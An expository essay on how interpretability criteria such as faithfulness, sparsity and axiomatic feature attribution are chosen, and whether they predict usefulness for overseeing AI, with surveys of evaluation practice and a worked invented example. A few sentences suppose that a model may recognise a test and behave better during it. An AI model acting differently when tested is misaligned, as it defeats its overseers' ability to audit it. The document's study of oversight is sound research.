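# How interpretability criteria are chosen, and whether they predict usefulness for overseeing AI

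## What is an interpretability criterion, and what would it mean for one to predict usefulness?

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI models produce the outputs they do. Researchers judge its methods by properties such as faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output), simplicity, sparsity (using few parts) and readability. Each of these properties is an interpretability criterion, also called a desideratum. The criteria matter to people overseeing a model because a faithful or simple explanation should make it easier to catch the model's errors, find its hidden defects or notice that it is deceiving its users. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, and the answer may differ between criteria and between tasks.

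### Why a trained network is hard to understand

A neural network takes in a text or an image as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of simple units called neurons, and outputs a prediction. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting billions of them in a large model until the outputs are good enough. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

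An engineer who has a copy of a neural network can print every weight and activation and still not know what the network has learned. She could read it neuron by neuron if each neuron stood for one concept, such as the colour blue, but a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, as Barez and colleagues explain. Each neuron in an ordinary network also connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

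Testing a model's outputs can miss flaws that matter to an overseer. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one of them relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has no bearing on the task. An X-ray classifier might identify sick patients by the typeface one hospital prints on its films, and score well on those films but poorly on another hospital's. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations because they can't test for everything that matters. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or fully define fair treatment, so people ask for the system's reasons and check those. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where mistakes do little harm or long use has already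 earned trust, as in sorting mail by postal code.

### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution is the oldest family of interpretability methods in wide use. It gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The result is usually a heat map over the pixels of an image or a score for each word of a text. Attributions indicate which inputs mattered, but not what the model did with them.

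Other methods explain by example. Some pick out the training examples that most helped or harmed the model's performance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites an early success in which researchers used such a method to find mislabelled training data. A counterfactual explanation uses an invented example. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with a higher income, which the model would have approved.

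Concept-based explanations use ideas that people already know, such as "striped" or "hostile in tone", instead of pixels and words. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, developers choose a list of concepts beforehand and make the model base every prediction only on those concepts.

A language model can also write its own explanation, either by reasoning before it answers or by justifying the answer afterwards. OpenAI finds the written reasoning of current models informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on it brittle. A fluent explanation can easily be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful.

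Some interpretability tools read the activations inside a network. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and those items then need labels. The natural language autoencoder, a newer tool described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), doesn't use a dictionary. It uses one network to turn an activation into English text and another to turn that text back into an activation. These are all white-box tools, meaning they need access to a model's internals, whereas black-box tools need only its inputs and outputs.

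### The jobs that explanations are supposed to help with

An oversight task is a job that a person, or an AI agent acting for people, does to keep a model under control.

Catching errors is the most familiar oversight task. A reviewer sees one output at a time, such as a diagnosis or an answer to a question, and decides whether to accept it. The typical failure is overreliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. In debugging, a developer works on the model itself to find and fix the cause of its mistakes. Auditing is harder because the auditor looks for defects or hidden behaviour without knowing what they are or whether any exist. Researchers test auditing tools with auditing games, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and another team tries to discover it. Detecting deception means telling when a model is misleading people, including those who check it.

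These jobs call for different information. A reviewer with a minute per case needs the reasons for one output, while an auditor with a week needs to know how the model behaves in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that explanation needs depend on whether the user wants to understand a single output (local) or the whole model (global), how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between safety applications, prioritizing scalability and robustness for monitoring a model in use, and the share of real problems found for auditing one. A criterion could therefore predict usefulness well for one task and poorly for another, so it has to be assessed against a specific task.

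### What a criterion describes

The many terms for interpretability criteria are used loosely. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026), which collects criteria from computer science, philosophy and law, finds the same terms applied to quite different things. Primarily, fairness is a property of the AI system, faithfulness is a property of the explanation method, trust is a property of the person using it, and accountability is a property of the institution around it. Confusing these properties leads to wasted work, such as trying to fix a biased system by redesigning the screen that explains it.

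The same work distinguishes criteria that people value for themselves, such as fairness, from those they value as means to something else, such as low complexity and intuitiveness. A criterion of the second kind is useful only to the extent that meeting it serves that further end, and many researchers take for granted that it does. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, came across many papers that treat a method as obviously explanatory because its output is short or in plain language. For research on model internals, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

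### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people, or present it to them, in terms they understand. Because this definition refers to people, it matters whether people take part in the evaluation, and the two researchers divide evaluations into three levels on that basis.

At the most demanding level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do the real task. If a method is meant for doctors diagnosing a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the researcher counts errors found or new facts discovered. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring the method's benefit against an exacting baseline, explanations that people have written for others doing the same job.

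Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can stand in for specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. They might also predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. How well people can do this is called simulatability.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features a model uses, and computes a score without testing human subjects. OpenAI used this approach on language models it had trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers cut the model down to the smallest set of connections that could still do the task, and treated smaller sets as more interpretable.

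Computed scores are inexpensive, fast and repeatable, but Doshi-Velez and Kim say they suit classes of models or properties "that have already been validated", for example in experiments with people. They also allow these scores when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Outside these cases, a researcher who shows that a new method is sparser than its rivals is assuming that someone else has shown sparsity to be worth having. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which scores can stand in for which real tasks.

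Most of the field has not done that groundwork. Suh and colleagues searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128, or 0.7%, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because a keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words. An earlier survey that they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found evaluation with users in one paper in five. But even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%, and some of the 128 did little more than ask participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was explainable.

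### Meeting a criterion, helping, and predicting help

Someone who reports that an interpretability method "works" may mean that it meets a criterion. A score is enough to show this, even if nobody has used the method for anything.

They may mean that the method helps on a task, which requires a comparison to show. Barez and colleagues define the benefit as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the probability without it. They make the same subtraction for debugging, using the probability that the person fixes the error. The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to beat standard alternatives, such as prompting the model. A tool that is better than no help at all may well be worse than a good prompt.

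Saying that a criterion predicts usefulness may also mean that methods that score higher on it help more on a task. This is called predictive validity. Establishing it requires scoring several methods and trying each on the same task, so a trial of one method is not enough, however well that method does. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method. Each cell would record the method's performance on the task, such as how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify young patients with pneumonia. Adding each method's criterion scores to the table would let anyone check which criteria go with success on which tasks. They also warned that the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment.

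The literature often measures the quality of explanations separately from their usefulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for explanations, excludes one metric because "it measures downstream utility rather than explanation quality". That separation is reasonable, but someone still has to test whether quality scores predict usefulness. People's opinions of an explanation don't show whether they do, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that computed metrics predict even those opinions poorly.

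### An invented example

In this made-up example, reviewers checking a model's answers catch 60% of its errors unaided. A laboratory has three explanation methods, A, B and C, which score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a measure of faithfulness. When it gives each method to a group of reviewers, their catch rate rises by 1, 6 and 3 percentage points respectively. The last two columns of the table show other gains the laboratory might have found.

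| Method | Faithfulness score | Gain found (points) | Gain if faithfulness were a valid guide | Gain if it were a valid guide but nothing helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | +6 | +3 | −2 |
| C | 0.4 | +3 | +1 | −5 |
| Correlation of score with gain | | −0.4 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

Every method helped, so the laboratory can truthfully say that explanations help catch errors. It can also say that method A is the most faithful of the three. But it has no grounds to suggest that A helps because it is faithful, or that an even more faithful method would help more.

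The correlation between the scores and the gains, on a scale from −1 to +1, is about −0.4. The three scores are 0.2 above, equal to, and 0.2 below their average of 0.6. The corresponding gains are 2.33 below, 2.67 above, and 0.33 below their average of 3.33. Multiplying each method's two deviations and adding the products gives −0.4, and dividing by the usual scaling factor, which is almost exactly 1 here, barely changes the result. A manager who chose the most faithful method would get a catch rate of 61%. Choosing at random would give her 63.3% on average, and choosing the best method would give her 66%.

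If faithfulness were a valid criterion for this task, methods with higher scores would produce larger gains, as in the fourth column. The manager could then choose a method by its score and skip the trial. An experiment that pooled the three methods and compared "explanation" with "no explanation" could not distinguish a valid criterion from a misleading one, because the average gain is 3.33 points in both cases.

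The two questions also have different answers in the last column. Faithfulness ranks the methods just as well there, but the best method adds nothing and the others make reviewers perform worse, as might happen if a persuasive explanation led them to accept wrong answers. Faithfulness would have high predictive validity, even though the right decision would be to use none of the methods.

In practice, three methods are too few to show whether a criterion predicts usefulness. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a criterion unrelated to usefulness would rank them correctly one time in six by chance. The laboratory would need to compare far more methods. The gains are also hard to measure, because distinguishing a gain of 1 point from a gain of 3 at the usual levels of statistical significance and power would take roughly 9,000 independent judgements per method.

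## On what grounds have interpretability criteria been proposed?

Researchers adopted most interpretability criteria without running comparisons like the one in the invented laboratory. They relied on their own sense of a good explanation, lists of what users want, psychology, the philosophy of science, law and ethics and, for some feature attributions, mathematical axioms. Some of these grounds give a reason to expect that explanations meeting the criteria will improve oversight, while others support a different conclusion, such as that people have a right to an explanation.

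### One word, several aims

The word "interpretability" covers several aims, which makes it hard to say whether a criterion for it is justified. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability to a gap between what developers train a model to do and what its users need. For example, a hiring algorithm should pick productive people and also choose ethically and legally, but developers can rarely turn those last two requirements into a number to optimize. People then ask for an explanation, hoping to check what the training objective leaves out.

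Lipton found five aims for interpretability in the literature: trusting the model, learning about cause and effect, knowing whether the model will work in new conditions, giving a human decision-maker useful information, and making decisions fair. These aims can call for different explanations. In a case that Lipton retells, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away. An explanation could have met the criterion of trust by making doctors comfortable with the model, yet failed to reveal this danger because it didn't expose the asthma rule.

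The properties that are said to make a model interpretable vary as much as the aims. A model might be transparent because a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, because each part has a plain meaning, or because researchers can prove how its training will turn out. Or it might stay opaque and come with post-hoc explanations, which are produced afterwards, such as heat maps. Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than neural networks. Researchers can prove that training a linear model reaches a single solution, but nobody can hold a whole model with thousands of inputs in mind. The weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

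Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a method interpretable to say which meaning they intend. For post-hoc explanations, he wants them to name an objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it; evidence that they achieve one objective doesn't show that they achieve the others.

### Intuition

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argues that the experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what will help lay users.

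Researchers often choose brevity as a criterion by intuition. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers treat short or plain-language output as obviously explanatory. They point out that a short text in a reader's own language can still confuse her, and they cite evidence that specialists can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped create.

Intuition is even less reliable as a guide to faithfulness, because an explanation can look right for the wrong reason. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some heat maps for image classifiers closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without access to the classifier. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognised its shape.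 But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that a heat map explains nothing about the classifier if it stays the same when researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

Suh and colleagues accept conciseness as a reasonable starting point. Intuition can suggest such hypotheses, but it can't show that reviewers will catch more errors with shorter explanations.

### What people say they want

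Other researchers base their criteria on the needs of the people involved. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* draws on a 2021 survey by Langer and colleagues of what various groups want from explainable AI, including acceptance (users are willing to adopt the system), controllability (people keep control of it) and satisfaction.

A survey of this kind can show what people want, and designers who ignore those wants may build tools that nobody uses. But what a group wants may not help oversight. For example, a company may want its staff to accept an AI system, but a reviewer who accepts the system's outputs too readily will miss errors.

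Nauta and colleagues compiled twelve properties of good explanations from the conceptual literature. Correctness is their name for faithfulness, and completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. The rationale for compactness, or small size, is psychological, since people can take in only a limited amount of information at once. Coherence is agreement with the user's background knowledge and beliefs.

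These properties can conflict, and a list of them gives a designer no basis for choosing which to give up. A complete explanation is rarely compact. When a model relies on something bizarre, such as the typeface on an X-ray film, a correct explanation will seem incoherent to a radiologist, even though she needs it.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he wants to replace intuition with evidence. He reports that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and biases affect which ones they select. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, in that speakers fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

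The research on contrast supports a criterion that Nauta and colleagues call contrastivity, which requires an explanation to show why the model gave one output rather than another. A reviewer of a scan that a model marked malignant probably wants to know why the model didn't mark it benign, so a contrastive explanation could direct her to the relevant evidence. This reason to expect better oversight is indirect, because the research is about people explaining things to each other.

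Selecting only one or two causes suits a reviewer with a minute per case, but it is riskier because the omitted cause may be the defect. People will also readily accept an explanation that suits human habits, even when it is wrong. Miller was concerned that people don't adopt AI systems they distrust, but more trust improves oversight only where the system deserves it.

### Standards from science

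Philosophers of science judge theories by explanatory virtues, such as simplicity or the ability to unify many facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this approach to explanations of a network's internals. These virtues are reasons to prefer one account of a network to another, but it takes further evidence to conclude that the preferred account would help an auditor find more defects.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, connect scientific standards to oversight more directly. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, each for a different oversight task. A developer fixing a fault needs a claim that an experiment could prove wrong, or she can't tell whether she has found the cause. An investigator looking for bad reasoning behind acceptable outputs needs findings that hold up on new inputs.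 Someone trying to prevent failures needs claims that predict which inputs will cause them.

Their example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. It has to give the doctor a gender, and it chooses the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that an investigator finds a neuron that drives this choice. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the system is guessing gender from profession, or it might respond to men, which would be no evidence of bias. The training data fit both readings, so only other inputs, such as sentences about female doctors, could distinguish them. An auditor who didn't test such inputs might report a bias that doesn't exist.

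This is a good argument that irreproducible claims will mislead an auditor, but a weaker one that reproducible claims will help her. A reproducible claim may concern something harmless, or a bias she might have found sooner by having the system translate a few hundred sentences.

### Law and ethics

Lawmakers can require explanations even if those explanations don't improve anyone's performance. When Lipton wrote, new European Union rules proposed to give people a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them, and to make those decisions contestable. He inferred that a useful explanation would have to present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and offer a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they proved false. He found that little published research on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

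*Transparency As Design Publicity* takes its criterion from political philosophy. It proposes a form of transparency that includes a measure of how far an algorithm achieves its goal and evidence of how that measure came about. It argues that all of an algorithm's decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions, if its goal is justifiable and it pursues that goal consistently and to a justifiable degree. This argument draws on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, in which a fair procedure can make its results fair.

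Arguments like these can show that a rejected loan applicant has a right to reasons for the decision, even if giving reasons never reduces errors. The right may also improve oversight, since she has a strong motive to look for mistakes in her own case. But she can find them only if the explanation describes the model accurately. Lipton warns that developers may, deliberately or not, optimize explanations to placate people. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised discrimination.

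### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that researchers evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because its plausibility makes the unfaithfulness hard for her to notice.

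Jacovi and Goldberg also invent an unfaithful explanation that helps users. A heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with real words more convincing, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Their example also shows that an unfaithful explanation can help people catch errors, because this one is a disguised signal of when to trust the output. It would be useless for debugging, because the highlighted words contain no information about why the model fails.

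People can't judge faithfulness by looking, Jacovi and Goldberg add, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers test it indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
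- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A researcher can then delete the highlighted words and see whether the prediction changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse these assumptions, and the one about two models is hard to reconcile with the case for interpretability. Lee and colleagues start from the observation that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts. A faithful method should explain those models differently, but under the assumption, different explanations would prove the method unfaithful.

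Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must be wrong on some inputs, and a critic can keep finding them. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, and ask when a method is faithful enough to be useful. That threshold depends on the task, so a faithfulness score alone can't show whether a method meets it.

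### Whether the aims require interpretability

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that interpretability deserves the importance it is given. She argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can assess whether a technical property captures interpretability. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, she also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Listing the units that fired in an artificial network doesn't justify its output, just as listing the neurons that fired in a person's brain doesn't justify her answer.

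Krishnan also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and that treating a lack of interpretability as the problem makes other solutions easy to miss. A bank, for instance, could check for discrimination by comparing approval rates for similar applicants from different groups, without explaining the model. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley suggests that people who can't understand how a system reached an output can at least have the means to challenge it.

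These alternatives work best when someone knows what to check. The bank can compare approval rates because it knows it is looking for discrimination. An auditor searching for unknown behaviour does not know what to compare, and a model that recognises a test may pass it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar argument, though not in reply to Krishnan. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in analysing activations, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the settings become more adversarial.

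Potts forecasts when interpretability will be needed, which doesn't show that current methods could meet the need. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, but her argument does support a demanding baseline: an explanation has to do better than any other available way to reach the same end. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats opacity in medical AI as a problem insofar as it may undermine making sure that models generalize and helping clinicians decide well with them.

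### Four kinds of justification

The taxonomy in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* helps sort these grounds. It classifies each criterion by its target, such as the model, the explanation or the user, and by its function. A criterion's function may be to produce knowledge, guide action, prevent harm, shape users' understanding and experience, or support moral and legal justification. The taxonomy also distinguishes four modes of justification. The last column of the table adds what would count against a criterion of each kind.

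| Mode of justification | What supports the criterion | Examples | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A measurable property or a formal proof | Accuracy, scalability | A contrary measurement or a flaw in the proof |
| Instrumental | Its value as a means to an end | Low complexity, intuitiveness | An experiment in which meeting it doesn't serve the end |
| Normative | An ethical or social commitment | Fairness, autonomy | A moral argument |
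| Meta-normative | A higher rule about which requirements apply | Legal compliance, informed consent | A legal or philosophical argument about that rule |

Meta-normative reasoning is needed to decide which requirement takes precedence when requirements clash. For example, some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible.

Experiments on usefulness directly test only instrumental justifications. If short explanations don't help reviewers catch errors, there is one less reason to prefer brevity, but a loan applicant still has a right to reasons. The same criterion can also have several justifications: people might value faithfulness as a contribution to knowledge, as part of a legal duty or as a means of catching errors. A trial with reviewers directly tests only the last.

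The taxonomy comes with a claim that goals such as trust and accountability rely on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. A graph shows these dependencies, with arrows running from each prerequisite to whatever needs it. In one worked example, a mandatory audit before a product reaches the market, legal compliance depends on properties of the AI system, which auditors can establish only if they can obtain and understand the explanations.

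Holding someone to account plausibly requires explanations that are not false. But accountability might require only some minimum of faithfulness and gain nothing from more, so faithfulness need not predict it. Some of the arrows in the graphs are also doubtful. In a second example, an AI system's robustness ultimately depends on the robustness of its explanations, although engineers can make a classifier robust without explaining it. The graphs are based on the literature and expert judgement. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* acknowledges that other experts might draw them differently and that they lack large-scale empirical validation.

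### How often researchers test with people

An instrumental justification for explanations aimed at people needs evidence from people. To measure how often researchers collect such evidence, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, and 361 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method. They read the main text of each paper and recorded how the method had been evaluated. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. One in five tested the method with users, which is the share that Suh and colleagues cite.

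The much lower figure from Suh and colleagues, 0.7%, comes from a broader and shallower search. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers. Three people then checked each of the 253 papers that matched a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation", and found that 16 were off topic and 109 had no human study. They did not check the other 18,001 papers on explainable AI.

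If one in five of the 18,254 papers had tested with users, there would be about 3,650 such papers instead of 128. Part of the gap comes from studies that the keyword search missed. The rest may come from different samples, since Nauta and colleagues calculated their share only from papers that introduced a method at a leading conference.

Neither survey specifically counted tests of usefulness, and many of the human studies were weak. Thirteen of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to evaluate tools for doctors, pilots or security experts, and others relied on two or three specialists. Eleven of the 253 papers cited an earlier critique by Miller and two colleagues, which had found no empirical testing in a sample of 23 papers. Awareness of the problem made little difference, as five of those eleven had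 no human evaluation either.

Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers object to user studies because participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and because the results rarely replicate. These are serious objections to measuring faithfulness with a user study, and Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement for that purpose. The objections are much weaker when the question is whether explanations help people, because a computed score can't answer that without evidence linking the score to what people do. Suh and colleagues add that researchers use standard machine learning datasets even though these also contain human biases and took a long time to collect.

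Nauta and colleagues see the most promise in building metrics of explanation quality into training, so that developers optimize models for explainability as well as accuracy. If no one has first tested the metrics on an oversight task, the resulting model could score well on them without being any easier to oversee.

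## What do mathematical axioms for explanations guarantee?

Some researchers justify a feature attribution method by listing properties that every attribution should have, called axioms, and proving that only one method satisfies them all. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call this strategy an "argument by derivation". Their model case is Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from a few requirements on degrees of belief. Such a proof shows which method follows from the axioms, but it doesn't show whether the axioms suit the question a debugger or an auditor is trying to answer, and the method's usefulness to them depends on that.

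### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. They write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, list four axioms that only Shapley's solution satisfies:

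- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the winnings of the full team minus those of the empty team.
- Equal treatment: two players who would add the same amount to every team get the same share.
- Consistency: a player who adds a fixed amount to every team gets exactly that amount, and the other players' shares stay as they would be without her.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

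For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when i joins, and average those changes.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation tool SHAP on this formula. In one of their examples, a model gives a patient a sickness score of 0 if she has no symptoms, 5 if she has only a fever or only a cough, and 2 if she has both. For a patient with both, fever raises the score from 0 to 5 if it is added first and lowers it from 5 to 2 if it is added second. Fever's share of the score is the average of +5 and −3, which is 1. Cough gets 1 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to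 the score of 2.

If either symptom cleared up, the score would rise from 2 to 5, but a doctor might take the symptoms' positive numbers to mean that each symptom makes the score worse.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

The axioms don't specify v(S), and most models can't run on an incomplete input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the known feature values. That average is hard to compute, so they also offer an approximation that assumes the features are independent, meaning that the known values carry no information about the missing ones.

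The two versions can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and the two features are always equal in the data, equally often 0 or 1. For an input where both are 1, the first version gives each feature 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the other. The second version gives 0.5 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Both results satisfy all four axioms, each for its own v. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's ethnicity needs the second version, since the first may give ethnicity a nonzero value merely because it is correlated with postcode.

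Even then, a score of zero does not show that a feature has no effect on the output. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the changes averaged in a Shapley value can cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two symptoms is present and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom changes the output by +1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing either symptom would change the output from 0 to 1.

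### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used axioms to design an attribution method for neural networks. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an input differs from a reference input in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They rejected the natural starting point, the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly, because it violates this axiom. For example, suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though the output is higher than it was at x = 0.

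A reference input stands for the absence of anything to explain, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the reference input. This property, called completeness, corresponds to efficiency in Shapley's axioms. It implies the sensitivity axiom, because when the two inputs differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in output.

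Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that the only methods satisfying completeness, linearity and two further axioms are those that add up gradients along some path, or an average of such methods. They show that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley's method averages over several paths, and the two methods can disagree. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and these are both 0 in the reference input but 1 and 3 in the actual input, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley's method gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that each uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients considers only a family of methods fixed in advance.

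### Why these axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available experiments for testing attribution methods. One test randomly changes the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the network's output falls. But the altered image may be unlike any in the training data, and the output could fall for that reason alone. No test they could think of separated the effects of altering the data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

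"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies its axioms mostly by appealing to what seems natural. It calls completeness "clearly desirable" when the size of a model's output matters, as in estimating insurance premiums. Part of the mathematics comes from economic research on how to share the cost of a project. People sharing a cost need shares that add up to the total, but it is less obvious why someone debugging a model needs attributions that add up.

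The same paper does describe some debugging. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. They also noticed that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. These finds are useful, but they illustrate a method the researchers had already chosen using the axioms. The researchers did not measure whether developers find more faults with Integrated Gradients than with a simpler tool.

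Lundberg and Lee did test their method with people, asking online participants to divide credit for the sickness score or for money three men had earned together. The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with two rival methods. Lundberg and Lee had assumed that a good explanation matches what people who understand the model would say. Participants did not have to catch an error or predict how the score would change if the cough went away. Neither set of axioms was justified using an oversight task.

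### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) showed that complete and linear attributions are, in the worst case, no better than guessing for telling whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower a model's output. A rule for inferring the answer from the attributions can be scored by adding its chance of being right on the worst model whose output rises to its chance of being right on the worst model whose output falls. A coin toss scores ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" scores 1 + 0 = 1. They proved that no rule can score more than 1.

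The theorem requires linearity, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets this condition, as does the version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features. The theorem also requires the reference input, or some of the reference inputs if there are several, to lie outside the neighbourhood that the debugger is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near one input places little restriction on its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

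The proof uses that freedom. In a model that is a sum of separate functions, linearity isolates one feature's function, and completeness sets its attribution to the function's value at the input minus its value at the reference. Changing the function only away from the input can therefore give the attribution any value. As a result, two models can have identical attributions even if, near the input, one model's output rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. Any rule that predicts this behavior from the attributions must give the same answer for both models, so its chance of being right about one equals its chance of being wrong about the other.

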